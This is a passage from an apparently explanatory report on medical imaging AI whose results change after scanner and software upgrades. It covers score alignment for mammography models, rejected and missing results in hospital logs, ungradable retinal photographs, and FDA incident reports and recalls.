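| **95%** | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Suppose the decision threshold is 0.27, so the model recalls 10% of women on the old software. On the new software, 0.27 lies five sixths of the way from 0.12 to 0.30, which gives it a rank of 75%, so the model recalls 25% of women. Alignment maps a new score of 0.43 to 0.27, which returns the recall rate to 10%. A new score of 0.50 lies 37% of the way from 0.43 to 0.62, so it maps to 0.27 + 0.37 × 0.18, or about 0.34.

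Aligning the scores has the same effect on recall decisions as raising the threshold from 0.27 to 0.43. It in effect sets a version-specific threshold that keeps the old recall rate, whereas Kheiron's thresholds equalize sensitivity and specificity. Alignment also returns all scores to the old scale, which matters if radiologists look at the score itself.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained their own research model on 12,285 cases, so their results are not a test of Mia, although several of them worked at Kheiron. For each new make of scanner, they drew 1,000 cases to fit the alignment, without using the diagnoses, and 2,500 others to test it. They repeated the draw 500 times. Alignment largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity on these scanners. It did the same for a second model, which detects cancer in pathology images, at two hospitals outside its training data.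 As few as 250 cases were enough to correct the balance on the mammography scanners.

Their simulated software update, which sharpened the images, also shows how quickly the method can react. The simulated clinic scanned 250 women a week, and the method fitted each week's alignment to images from the previous two weeks. In the first week after the update, all of those images were old, so the method could not correct for the change. In the second week, half were old, and from the third week all were new.

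A real clinic may be slower. The researchers recommend about 500 cases and a separate alignment for each scanner. The two Grampian months shown above for Mia on version 1.8 had 332 and 223 screens, so at that pace a unit would need about two months to collect 500 cases.

### When alignment removes a real change

Alignment keeps the recall rate fixed, so it corrects for a real rise in cancer as if it were a scanner effect. Suppose a model recalls 1,000 of 10,000 women, including 92 of the 100 who have cancer. The next year, the scanner is the same but 400 of the 10,000 women have cancer. Without alignment, the model would recall about 368 women with cancer and 880 without, or 1,248 in total. Alignment lowers the scores until only 1,000 remain above the threshold. About 248 women are therefore no longer recalled, and some of them have cancer.

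The method's published *Peer Review File* records a dispute over this weakness. One anonymous referee objected that nothing would stop an automated version from being misapplied to other kinds of shift. Another asked for an experiment, so the researchers tested the method on pathology images from the same hospitals, changing only the share that contained cancer. The larger the change in that share, the further alignment moved the scores, although image acquisition had not changed. The researchers present this as evidence that the method can help detect a shift, but it also shows that the cause cannot be inferred from the size of the correction.

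The first referee also argued that alignment cannot restore performance if the new images make the model worse at ranking patients. The researchers accept this limit but reply that their models kept their AUC on every new scanner and that models often do so in practice.

*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested the commercial model ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from three devices in a Swiss screening programme. The model's scores run from 0 to 100, and a single threshold of 23 gave the best overall result. The median score was 3 on the Philips device, 10 on the Siemens device and 8 on the GE device. With the common threshold, the model marked 5.0% of the Philips mammograms as suspicious and missed 12 of the 33 cancers that human readers had found, compared with two of 62 on the Siemens device and two of 20 on the GE device.

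Separate thresholds of 16 for Philips, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens reduced the share of mammograms classed as suspicious from 18.6% to 12.7%. On the Philips device, however, the model still missed eight of the 33 cancers. Blum and colleagues suspect that its training included too few images from that device, and suggest that a programme may have to stop using the model on it. They chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, so the results may be slightly optimistic. They also compared devices that served different women, rather than one device over two periods.

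### Later evidence from other products and periods

A second product has also had a higher recall rate on the Selenia Dimensions. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 women from five NHS services. It recalled 10.9% of the 4,692 women screened on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of the 77,840 screened on the Lorad Selenia. Kelly and colleagues later describe this kind of change as a doubling, but the ratio here is 1.7. Each machine screened different women, so the machine may not explain the whole difference. Still, Kheiron had calibrated Mia on the Lorad Selenia before its preset threshold failed on the Selenia Dimensions. Because two unrelated products were affected, the problem is less likely to be peculiar to Mia.

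The same team then ran Google's system silently at two London services in late 2023 and early 2024, with thresholds set from historical data. After about two weeks, the system's recall rates were 11.3% and 12.3%, while the first readers' were 3.8% and 5.3%. The team raised the thresholds, aiming for a recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. In the second period, the system recalled 6.7% at one service, which met the target, and 10% at the other, which did not. The first readers recalled 4.7% at both.

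Kelly and colleagues attribute the drift to the services' newer machines, human readers who had become more specific, and a difference between the two periods in the share of women with cancer. The breast-level AUC was 0.98 in both the historical and the live data, which suggests that most of the problem lay in the threshold. But without staggered changes like those in Grampian, nobody can say how much of the rise came from the scanners. The ultrasound study by Cai and colleagues isolates the effect of a real software update by measuring the same patients with both versions, but it doesn't follow a service over time.

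Grampian later used Mia in live screening, running version 3 of the model on 10,889 women between February and October 2023 (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Because of the earlier findings, the service paused all hardware and software changes to its mammography machines during the study. When Mia flagged a woman for recall and the human readers did not, her case went to an additional human review. In 1,345 such reviews, the reviewers recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. A threefold rise in Mia's recall rate would have added thousands of reviews.

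Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia before the study, but time and governance constraints prevented it, so the service used thresholds from the earlier data. Mia's recall rate was 14.6%, compared with 13.0% in the retrospective study. The researchers suggest that natural variation or a change in the machines' software between the two studies could explain the difference. Sampling error alone would rarely produce such a difference with this many women, but a change in the version of Mia may also have contributed. Running the old version on the 2023 images would help show whether the model or its input was responsible.

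## Hospital logs of rejected and missing results

Recall rates revealed the problems in Grampian and London, but they exist only for studies that a model has read. To learn about the others, an investigator needs the hospital's logs. Unlike incident databases, which collect only reported problems, logs also record successful jobs, so they can be used to calculate a failure rate.

Few hospitals have published logs of rejected or missing results. Mayo Clinic's 17 in-house algorithms together run more than 10,000 times a week, but Cook and colleagues began to monitor them in earnest only in spring 2024. Before then, the team often learned of missing results from radiologists who were waiting to finish their reports.

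### A renamed MRI series

One of the 17 algorithms maps bundles of nerve fibres from MRI scans and runs about 29 times in an average week. At one point its weekly count fell to zero, but no alert went out because no job had failed. The team noticed the gap in a weekly e-mail that lists each algorithm's runs, and on a control chart, which plots the counts against limits for normal variation. They traced the images back towards the scanner and found that the MRI technologists had changed the series description, so the routing rule no longer matched. Support staff ran the algorithm on request until the team updated the rule.

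The count for another algorithm, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, also fell to zero. This time the scanners were still producing series with the right description, and the cause was a change in the hospital's technical architecture. The two charts looked alike, so the count could show that studies had gone missing but not why.

Hospitals need to count each algorithm's runs separately, because the total may barely change when one algorithm stops. Mayo Clinic's body composition algorithm averages 8,158 runs a week, about 78% of the total. When the nerve-fibre algorithm stopped, the total would have dropped by only 0.3%.

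Even separate counts work poorly for rarely used algorithms. Two of the 17 average four runs a week, and if the number varies purely by chance, each will have a week with no runs about once a year. Partial losses are also hard to see. If three scanners supply equal shares of the 29 weekly nerve-fibre studies and one starts using a new description, the count falls to about 19. With limits at three standard deviations, a common choice, the chart would raise an alarm only below 13.

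Counts can also be too high. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (Vijjhalwar, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how five NHS hospitals installed software that looks for spinal fractures on CT. At one hospital, a faulty forwarding rule sent the software more than 100 copies of the same scan. Twelve weeks of troubleshooting did not find the cause, so the vendor limited the site to one scan per patient per day. A weekly count of runs there would have made the service look busier than it was. Counting distinct studies instead of runs avoids this error.

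### Photon-counting scans that crashed a vessel model

Another Mayo Clinic model outlines the carotid arteries and the circle of Willis, a ring of arteries at the base of the brain. Imaging specialists correct the outline and then make a 3D picture of the vessels. When the model produced an outline, their median turnaround time was 19 minutes. When it failed, they had to outline the vessels by hand, and the median was 44 minutes. The difference may overstate the time the model saves, because many of the failures involved unusually large scans, which may take longer to outline by hand.

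These were technical failures, so the specialists could see that something was wrong and filed tickets. But each case looked unique, and the pattern became clear only in the annual review for 2024. The monthly failure rate had risen through much of that year, while its running average stayed below 5%. A recent rise has little effect on an average over a long period. If 1% of jobs fail in each of 11 months and 20% fail in the twelfth, the average monthly rate for the year is 2.6%.

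For the review, the team compared failed scans with successful ones. Scans from the new photon-counting machines failed far more often than scans from conventional CT (p < 0.001), but many of them succeeded. The failures were concentrated among scans with large image matrices and thin slices, which the new machines often produce. A 1,024 × 1,024 slice has four times as many pixels as a 512 × 512 slice, and halving the slice thickness doubles the number of slices, so a scan with both changes contains eight times as much data. Jobs on the large images often ran for more than an hour before they stopped, longer than a specialist needed to do the work unaided.

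Cook and colleagues conclude that the image dimensions, rather than the detector itself, caused the failures. Resampling a failed scan to 512 × 512 pixels and thicker slices, then running it again, could confirm this. If the scan ran normally, the detector could not be the reason for the crash.

The team changed the routing rules to exclude images larger than 512 × 512 or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, so the specialists no longer wait for jobs that would probably crash. The change also removes these scans from the count of attempted jobs, which lowers the failure rate even though the model is no more capable. A hospital that makes such a change should log each excluded scan with a reason, or scans that used to fail visibly will have no result and no record of why.

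The new rule still admits photon-counting scans of ordinary dimensions. Cook and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the photon-counting scans the model completed, so it is unknown whether it outlined the vessels correctly. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because the developers had used only conventional CT scans and the team began work on a new model to handle differences in contrast as well as image size. Size can explain a crash, but a difference in contrast would be more likely to produce a poor outline in a job logged as a success.

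Mayo Clinic may already have the data to check this, at least for the three algorithms whose corrected outlines it keeps. Each year it reviews how the overlap between the original and corrected outlines varies with scan settings. Comparing this overlap for conventional and photon-counting scans would show whether the new scans needed more correction. A specialist checks every outline from the vessel model before anyone uses it, so a gross error would mostly add editing time.

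### Rejections and ratings in Montreal

Between 6 June and 22 July 2026, the Montreal Heart Institute used PACS-AI to run three models on X-ray videos of the heart's arteries. Kadoury and colleagues report that the platform logged 607 jobs from 413 studies, each pairing one study with one model. It rejected 92 jobs (15.2%), all because there was no diagnostic coronary angiography series. The other 515 jobs ran to completion.

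The failure rate per patient can differ from the rate per job because more than one model may reject the same study. The 92 failures came from 31 of the 413 studies (8%) if all three models rejected the same ones, or from 92 studies (22%) if each failure came from a different study.

Kadoury and colleagues attribute none of these rejections to a scanner change. But if a scanner update gave angiography series a new label, the log could show the same reason for rejection. Opening some of the rejected studies would show which had happened. The platform was right to reject them if they contain no coronary angiography, but if they contain it under an unfamiliar label, the routing rule is out of date.

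A job counts as completed even if its result is wrong, so the 515 completed jobs may include wrong results. One of the three models, DeepRV, grades how well the right side of the heart pumps. It had an AUC of 0.80 in internal validation but only 0.55, close to chance, in patients with a severe heart attack caused by a blocked right coronary artery.

The platform also lets clinicians rate the results. In the 13 weeks to 3 August 2026, they gave 638 ratings, of which 498 were positive and 140 negative. Each negative rating came with a reason.

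| Reason for the negative rating | Ratings |
|---|---|
| **Missed a clinically relevant finding** | 41 |
| **Disagreement over a measurement** | 33 |
| **Unclear or wordy text** | 24 |
| **Wrong series or wrong side of the body** | 19 |
| **Slow result** | 14 |
| **Other** | 9 |

The 19 ratings for a wrong series or side are especially relevant to changes in labels and export settings. Such an error goes unnoticed unless someone compares the result with the study. The 33 measurement disagreements are harder to interpret, because the clinician's measurement may be the wrong one.

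Clinicians rated only 14.9% of the reports that the platform returned, which implies a total of about 4,280. The share of all reports that deserve a negative rating is 3.3% if clinicians would have been satisfied with every unrated report, and 21.9% if the unrated reports resemble the rated ones. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians look more often at flagged cases and at cases where the model disagrees with other findings, so the approval rate is a biased estimate of accuracy. Clinicians may also approve plausible wrong answers, which are the silent failures that an investigator most wants to find.

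The ratings also can't show how many of the 515 completed jobs were wrong, because they cover a longer period and every model on the platform, including some whose results clinicians did not yet use in care.

### Ungradable photographs of the retina

Eye screening has the clearest examples of AI systems designed to reject unusable images. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness if not treated in time. Screening programmes photograph the retina and refer people with signs of disease. If a photograph is too blurred or dark to show the relevant anatomy, an AI system can mark it ungradable rather than output an unreliable grade.

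Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied Google's system at 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses took the photographs. They found that clinics with few resources had difficulty achieving the image quality the system required. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). A 2026 review in Retinal Physician gives rejection rates of 8% to 39% for the Thai programme.

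The system rejected photographs for several reasons, including poor lighting in some clinics and the pace of screening, with nurses seeing dozens of patients an hour. Slow internet connections also delayed screening, because the system had to upload each image for analysis, but they did not affect whether a photograph could be graded. One nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

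American data suggest that the share of usable photographs depends heavily on who takes them. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports on research at Temple University in Philadelphia, presented in 2024. In nine primary care settings, 42.5% of the photographs were ungradable, compared with 14.5% in two eye clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care, while the eye clinics had a photographer trained in eye imaging. Some of the primary care images showed an eyelid or curtains. All the operators had been trained on the device, so the lead researcher suspected that some were rushed, out of practice or no longer interested. The two groups of patients also differed, so the operators may not account for the whole gap.

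Rejection rates can be high even without a strict AI system. In *A 15 month experience with a primary care-based telemedicine screening program*, human clinicians could read only 67.4% of the photographs, compared with about 85% in a similar programme. The staff had not dilated the patients' pupils, and the researchers concluded that the staff needed more training with the camera.

Some eyes are hard to photograph with any camera. A dense cataract, for example, blocks the view of the retina, as *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* points out, and the patient then needs to go to an eye clinic.

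There is less evidence about the cameras themselves. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* reports that the Thai national programme used Kowa and Nidek models with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration approved IDx's algorithm in April 2018 for images from a Topcon camera. These facts show that cameras vary and that approval can depend on the camera, but not how often a new camera makes photographs ungradable.

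A clinic can look for the cause by breaking down its own rejection rate. The table shows the pattern expected from each cause.

| Likely cause | Pattern in the rejected photographs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera or its software** | The rate rises on the date of the change, for all operators | Test the new camera with the AI system |
| **Lighting** | The rate differs between rooms, with the same camera and staff | Darken the room |
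| **Operator** | The rate differs between staff who use the same camera and room | Train staff and review their images |
| **Patient** | Repeat photographs fail too, especially in older people | Dilate the pupils or refer the patient |

Several changes can coincide, as with the Grampian upgrades. A clinic that buys a new camera may also put it in a different room and give it to staff who have never used one.

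### What a rejection costs the patient

In the Thai clinics, the system at first referred every patient with an ungradable image to an eye specialist. These patients had to go to another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. The nurses were frustrated because they believed some of the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes, and they sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit the images.

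Under the older procedure, nurses e-mailed batches of normal-looking images to an ophthalmologist for review. The ophthalmologist typically replied within one to two weeks, according to Beede and colleagues, though MIT Technology Review puts the wait at up to ten weeks. The AI system could answer in under ten minutes, but a patient with a borderline image might now have to travel, when e-mailing the image would previously have been enough.

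The researchers therefore changed the study's protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images together with the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This saved some patients an unnecessary journey and the worry that came with it, but every review takes some of a specialist's time.

Thailand had only 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and it aimed to screen 60% of those people each year. If one in five screened patients received an ungradable result, 540,000 people a year would need another assessment, or 2,700 per specialist. The true number depends on how many photographs nurses can successfully retake.

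The failure rate also depends on whether the unit is the image or the patient. Suppose a clinic takes one photograph of each eye and 20% of the photographs are ungradable. Then 36% of patients have at least one ungradable eye if the failures are independent, but only 20% do if failures always affect both eyes. In the American telemedicine programme, 54.9% of all referrals were for patients with at least one eye that the graders could not assess.

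Many people do not attend a second appointment. Retinal Physician describes a randomized trial in young people with diabetes, in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given a standard referral. A patient whose photograph the system rejects is in a similar position to those given a referral. The trial did not study rejected patients, who may be more likely to go if a nurse tells them the first test failed.

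Most people with an ungradable photograph turn out to have no retinopathy, but a substantial minority may have it. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening images were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had ungradable images again. Between 10.0% and 38.4% therefore had retinopathy at the second screening, depending on how many people in the last group had it. Some may have developed it between the screenings.

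### Accuracy figures that leave out rejected patients

Researchers often report only nonrejected accuracy, which leaves out the images the model could not grade. This is reasonable for measuring how well the model reads a good photograph, but misleading for a clinic that wants to know how many of its patients with disease the system will find.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have serious retinopathy. The system rejects 200 people, including 30 of those 100. Among the 800 it accepts, it correctly refers 64 of the 70 people with serious retinopathy and wrongly refers 34 of the other 730. These results give three different pairs of sensitivity and specificity figures, depending on how the rejected people are counted.

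| Treatment of the 200 rejected people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **Left out** | 64 of 70 (91%) | 696 of 730 (95%) |
| **Counted as referred** | 94 of 100 (94%) | 696 of 900 (77%) |
| **Counted as receiving no correct answer** | 64 of 100 (64%) | 696 of 900 (77%) |

The top row's figures look best overall, but they do not reflect the 170 people without serious retinopathy who have to return or travel elsewhere. The middle row describes the screening service if every rejected person attends the specialist appointment. If only 22% attend, as in the trial's standard-referral group, the service finds about 71 of the 100 cases instead of 94.

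Google's later Thai trial shows why a clinic needs more than accuracy figures. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for vision-threatening retinopathy. The trial referred 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%), but that total combines patients with disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight, so it does not show how many had to travel only because of a bad photograph. The trial also excluded people if neither eye could be photographed.

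Excluding patients from an accuracy analysis can hide silent failures as well as rejections. In *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, clinicians judged the images of eight people to be ungradable. The AI system marked six people's images as poor quality but still gave a result, and it apparently gave no warning for the other two. The researchers excluded all eight people because they had no reliable diagnosis to compare with. This is understandable, but it means the accuracy results don't cover the cases in which the system's quality check mattered most. The researchers advise clinics to refer patients whose images the system marks as poor.

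Exclusion rules can be quite detailed. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) classed an image as ungradable if its two quality graders disagreed about whether it was gradable. It excluded patients who missed their follow-up screening. If primary care had photographed only one eye, it compared only that eye, so disease in the other eye would not count as a miss. The Vietnamese study of human graders instead included ungradable images and gave each patient a single outcome, which is closer to how a screening programme works.

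Photographs do not fail at random, so leaving out people whose photographs failed distorts the figures more than random failures would. In the Scottish data, people with ungradable images had a mean age of 72, and their blood pressure, cholesterol, blood sugar and weight also differed from those of people with successful photographs. An accuracy figure that omits them is based on a group healthier or sicker than the patients who come to the clinic, and it is hard to know which.

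These omissions can make a harmful equipment change look like an improvement. Suppose a clinic's system finds 76 of 80 cases of retinopathy in eyes that are easy to photograph and 12 of 20 in eyes with cataracts, for a sensitivity of 88%. The clinic then buys a camera that takes poor photographs of eyes with cataracts, and the system rejects all 20 of those cases. Its sensitivity on the accepted photographs rises to 95%, although it now finds 76 cases instead of 88. A clinic that tracked the number of rejected patients alongside sensitivity would see that rejections had risen too.

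## Incident reports, recalls and interviews with radiologists

The main public record of device problems across the United States is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's database of reports on medical devices. The FDA receives more than two million of these reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. The FDA planned to replace MAUDE in May 2026 with AEMS, a system that also covers drugs and vaccines.

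### How a problem enters the database

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must by law report some events, while doctors, patients and others may report voluntarily. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the rules. A manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It usually has 30 days to report, or five if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public.

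If a model rejects a study after a scanner change, the rejection may not be serious enough to report under these rules, because the radiologist usually reads the scan without the model. The same is true of most missing results, although delays can be dangerous in emergencies. For example, MAUDE has two reports about a patient-monitoring platform that failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. A silent failure is more likely to be serious enough to report, because a missed cancer or bleed can cause grave harm, but someone has to discover the error before it can be reported.

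### What "data input" means in 266 reports

Researchers searched MAUDE for 508 devices from published lists of medical AI. They found 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021 on 25 devices that they could confirm used machine learning. Manufacturers filed 241 of these reports. The researchers attributed 218 reports (82%) to data input, but in 203 of those the device had failed to capture any data, mostly because of mechanical or electrical faults. Scanner arms moved on their own, parts broke or overheated, and machines failed to switch on. The 82% figure is therefore not strong evidence that unsuitable images are the main danger.

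One model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports (69%). If all 184 belong in the data-input category, only 34 of the other 82 reports (41%) do. A loose compression plate on this machine counts as a problem with an AI device, even though the fault is unrelated to the AI.

The other 15 data-input reports, in which the device captured faulty data, are closer to acquisition shift. Some images had artefacts or missing edges, and in others a known lesion was barely visible. The usual remedies were to recalibrate the machine, replace worn parts or restart it, which suggests a fault in the machine rather than a new scanner or software version. None of the published examples involves a hospital that replaced a scanner, updated its software or changed an export setting.

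A few individual cases do resemble the failures in earlier sections:

- A radiotherapy planning system had trouble importing CT scans. This is the nearest example to a format problem, and the user could see it.
- Someone gave another planning system the wrong kind of density curve, and seven patients received more radiation than intended. Such systems use a curve to convert CT values into tissue density, so a hospital that kept its old curve after buying a new scanner could make a similar error.
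- Software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT gave two values, 0.83 and 0.92, that suggested no significant problem in a patient who had had a heart attack. A second analysis gave less than 0.50 and 0.74, and the patient needed an emergency procedure.

The blood-flow case is a silent failure that the repeat analysis exposed. The researchers classified it as an algorithm error, one of 25 in the set, but it is unclear from the published description whether anything about the scan contributed.

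Patients came to harm in 10 of the 18 reports about mistakes by users (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 about the device itself (13%). The reported mistakes are probably worse than average, though, because users have little reason to tell the manufacturer about harmless ones.

### Two products with most of the reports

Babic and colleagues analysed 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on AI devices cleared through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Of these reports, 594 (63%) concern two products that do not analyse medical images. One identifies microbes from laboratory samples, and the other is a home blood glucose monitor.

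They also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. Their table doesn't support this, because the four largest product categories contain only 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%.

One mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports. Those 184 can't all be in this dataset, because no category apart from the two leading products has more than 101. The two analyses cover overlapping years of the same database, yet their most-reported devices differ completely, so the ranking depends heavily on which devices the researchers include. One device with 11,848 search results was excluded from the 266-report analysis because its use of machine learning could not be confirmed.

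Even a relevant report may lack the details an investigator needs. The event date is missing from 32% of the 943 reports, so nobody can compare those events with the date of a scanner upgrade. The field for where the event happened is empty or marked "No information" in every report. The event type can also mislead. Both reports classified as deaths concern users of the glucose monitor, with no indication in either case that the monitor was involved.

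Babic and colleagues mainly object that MAUDE has no way to report drift. They discuss covariate shift and concept drift (a change in the relationship between inputs and the correct answer). Their examples involve different patients rather than different scanners, but the objection applies equally to acquisition shift. If a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of disease and only 30 have it, the device is clearly miscalibrated. No single patient's result proves this, because a well-calibrated device would also give some healthy patients an 80% chance.

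In Grampian, for example, each additional case that Mia flagged for recall after the upgrade would have looked like an ordinary false positive, and a report about one patient has no field for a monthly recall rate. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also submit quarterly reports on changes in training data and conditions of use. This would help with changes the manufacturer knows about, but a hospital can update a scanner without telling the company that supplies its AI.

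### Later counts of reports and recalls

Recalls are a second source of evidence. The FDA counts some corrections and warnings to users as recalls, so a recalled product may stay in use. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices until August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). They also searched MAUDE and the safety notices published by regulators in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 826 devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled.

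This search found no earlier warning for about half of the recalled devices. Some reports may exist under a name the search missed, and a manufacturer can find a fault in its own tests before any user complains. The absence of reports is therefore weak evidence that a device works properly.

Ren and colleagues recorded which kinds of problem had been reported for each device. Of the recalled devices, 12 had a report about use, 11 about software and 10 about output. They conclude that problems with use most often triggered recalls, but the counts don't establish this, because a device can have a report about use and be recalled for another reason. None of these categories distinguishes problems caused by a changed scanner from those with other causes.

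AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes another recall study, which found 182 recall events for 60 of 950 AI devices. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. Silent failures therefore lead to recalls, at least when someone detects them, but "measurement error" covers far more than errors caused by a new scanner.

Reports on stand-alone image-reading software remain rare. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a count by the consultancy Hardian Health, lists 244 authorized devices in ten product categories with no reports or recalls. The count is not fully reliable. It gives zero reports for software that flags urgent scans, while Babic and colleagues found two in the same category. It also describes all 244 as radiology devices, although 20 are for endoscopy or pathology. Even so, two reports would still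 be very few for 244 devices. Hardian Health says radiologists often see these products make mistakes, and concludes that neither users nor manufacturers are reporting them.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found adverse event reports for 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023, a lower rate than for other devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway. The lower rate could mean that AI devices are safer or that their errors are harder to recognize.

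### A recall over a plausible wrong number

A February 2025 recall shows how an ordinary software fault can cause a silent failure. The recalled program, MIM, is used to view and measure medical images, including PET scans. Doctors use its standardized uptake value (SUV), a measure of how strongly tissue takes up a radioactive tracer, to judge whether a cancer is active or responding to treatment. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MIM* (2025), versions 7.2.0 to 7.2.6 could display a maximum SUV that was too high when a user fused two images with different fields of view.

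The program still produced a number, and a high SUV is believable in a cancer patient. If a tumour's maximum SUV fell from 8 to 5 after chemotherapy but the program displayed 8, the treatment would appear to have failed, and a doctor might change it.

This was a software fault, not an AI failure. The FDA gives the cause as "Software design", and the recall notice does not mention AI. The case is relevant because the error depended on a particular combination of images. MIM's default workflows never fused images with different fields of view, so their values were correct. A hospital with a custom workflow could have triggered the fault by changing the field of view on one scanner, without altering MIM.

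The manufacturer advised customers with affected workflows not to use the maximum SUV when assessing disease. The recall covered 352 units in the United States and many other countries. The notice doesn't include the number of patients with wrong values, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate, even though this silent failure was confirmed and well described.

### How radiologists notice problems

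Reports depend on what people in hospitals notice. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) approached 36 radiologists who had experience of AI or an interest in it. They interviewed 16, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still in early testing, so many answers describe initial evaluations rather than routine checks.

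The most common method was to compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports by hand afterwards. This can reveal a silent failure if the radiologist reached the right diagnosis independently. But if the radiologist had accepted the AI's answer, the report would match the AI's result even when both were wrong.

Some departments let radiologists save interesting or incorrect cases in a separate folder, or scan a QR code to fill in a feedback form. Staff using software that outlines organs corrected the outlines and discussed the corrections at meetings. Only one radiologist described using language software to extract diagnoses from reports automatically, which lets departments check far more cases. Others doubted that such software was accurate enough, because its errors could be mistaken for the AI's.

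Several participants said that colleagues did not record errors consistently, because it took time and brought them no benefit. One pointed out that people are more likely to click a feedback button for an error than for a correct result, so an error rate based on this feedback is biased, as is one based on the clinicians' ratings in Montreal.

Participants most often complained about a lack of time and resources. One had done the work unpaid, and another had no monitoring advice from the vendor and no way to send feedback. Participants also lacked an agreed definition of an "AI adverse event" and a clear procedure for reporting one. A radiologist who spots a wrong answer may therefore not know whether it counts as an incident or an expected error.

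Chow had previously been a radiologist, worked for a radiology AI company during the study, and already knew nine of the 16 participants. The sample is small, and the participants were all interested in AI. Departments without such a person probably monitor less, so the interviews may make current practice look better than it is.

### Why report counts can't give the ratio

It is tempting to count the reports about rejected scans and the reports about wrong answers, and to treat the result as the ratio of visible rejections to silent failures. But each count depends on three quantities:

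reports = failures × share that someone notices × share of those that someone reports

The table shows two invented hospitals, each with 100 visible rejections after a scanner change. Hospital B has ten times as many silent failures as Hospital A.

| | Visible rejections, either hospital | Silent failures, Hospital A | Silent failures, Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Studies affected** | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
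| **Staff notice** | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| **Staff report** | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose two hospitals each file nine reports of rejections and one of a silent failure. In Hospital A the two kinds of failure are equally common, while in Hospital B silent failures are ten times as common as rejections. More reports of the same kind would not help distinguish the two cases, because the share of silent failures that staff notice would still be unknown.

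A rejected study is easier to notice than a plausible wrong answer because it leaves a gap or an error message and often creates extra work, as the vessel model's crashes did at Mayo Clinic. A plausible wrong answer creates no immediate work, and if it is negative, the radiologist may move on to the next scan. But missing results can also escape notice unless someone counts the runs.

Even people who notice a problem may not report it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists three general reasons: staff don't connect the event with the device, they don't know how to report it, or reporting is not part of the local culture. Babic and colleagues add that doctors may ignore a product that isn't useful. Stogiannos, Cuocolo and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recognising errors in AI implementation in radiology* that negative research results about AI often go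 unpublished too. They list equipment changes and upgrades among the causes of failure after deployment.

For these reasons, reports to a hospital's help desk or a vendor probably understate silent failures relative to rejections. The direction of the bias is less certain in MAUDE, because the reporting rules exclude many harmless rejections but require a report when a wrong answer contributes to a serious injury. The FDA warns in *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* that reports alone cannot establish how often an event occurs or what caused it. Events go unreported, and nobody knows how often each device is used.

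A manufacturer that looks for silent failures can also make its product appear worse, because a competitor with the same error rate could file no reports if it never checked its negative results. HeartFlow, which makes software for estimating blood flow from heart CT, regularly reviews its own results and reports potential false negatives to the FDA, according to Hardian Health. The consultancy counted 137 reports in HeartFlow's product category and calls the company's reviews excellent practice. Babic and colleagues describe one case in which HeartFlow traced a false negative to a mistake by its own analyst rather than to the software.

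## Tests of methods that detect changed inputs

Monitoring software can compare new studies with earlier ones, without waiting for someone to notice a mistake. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, write the comparison as

δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

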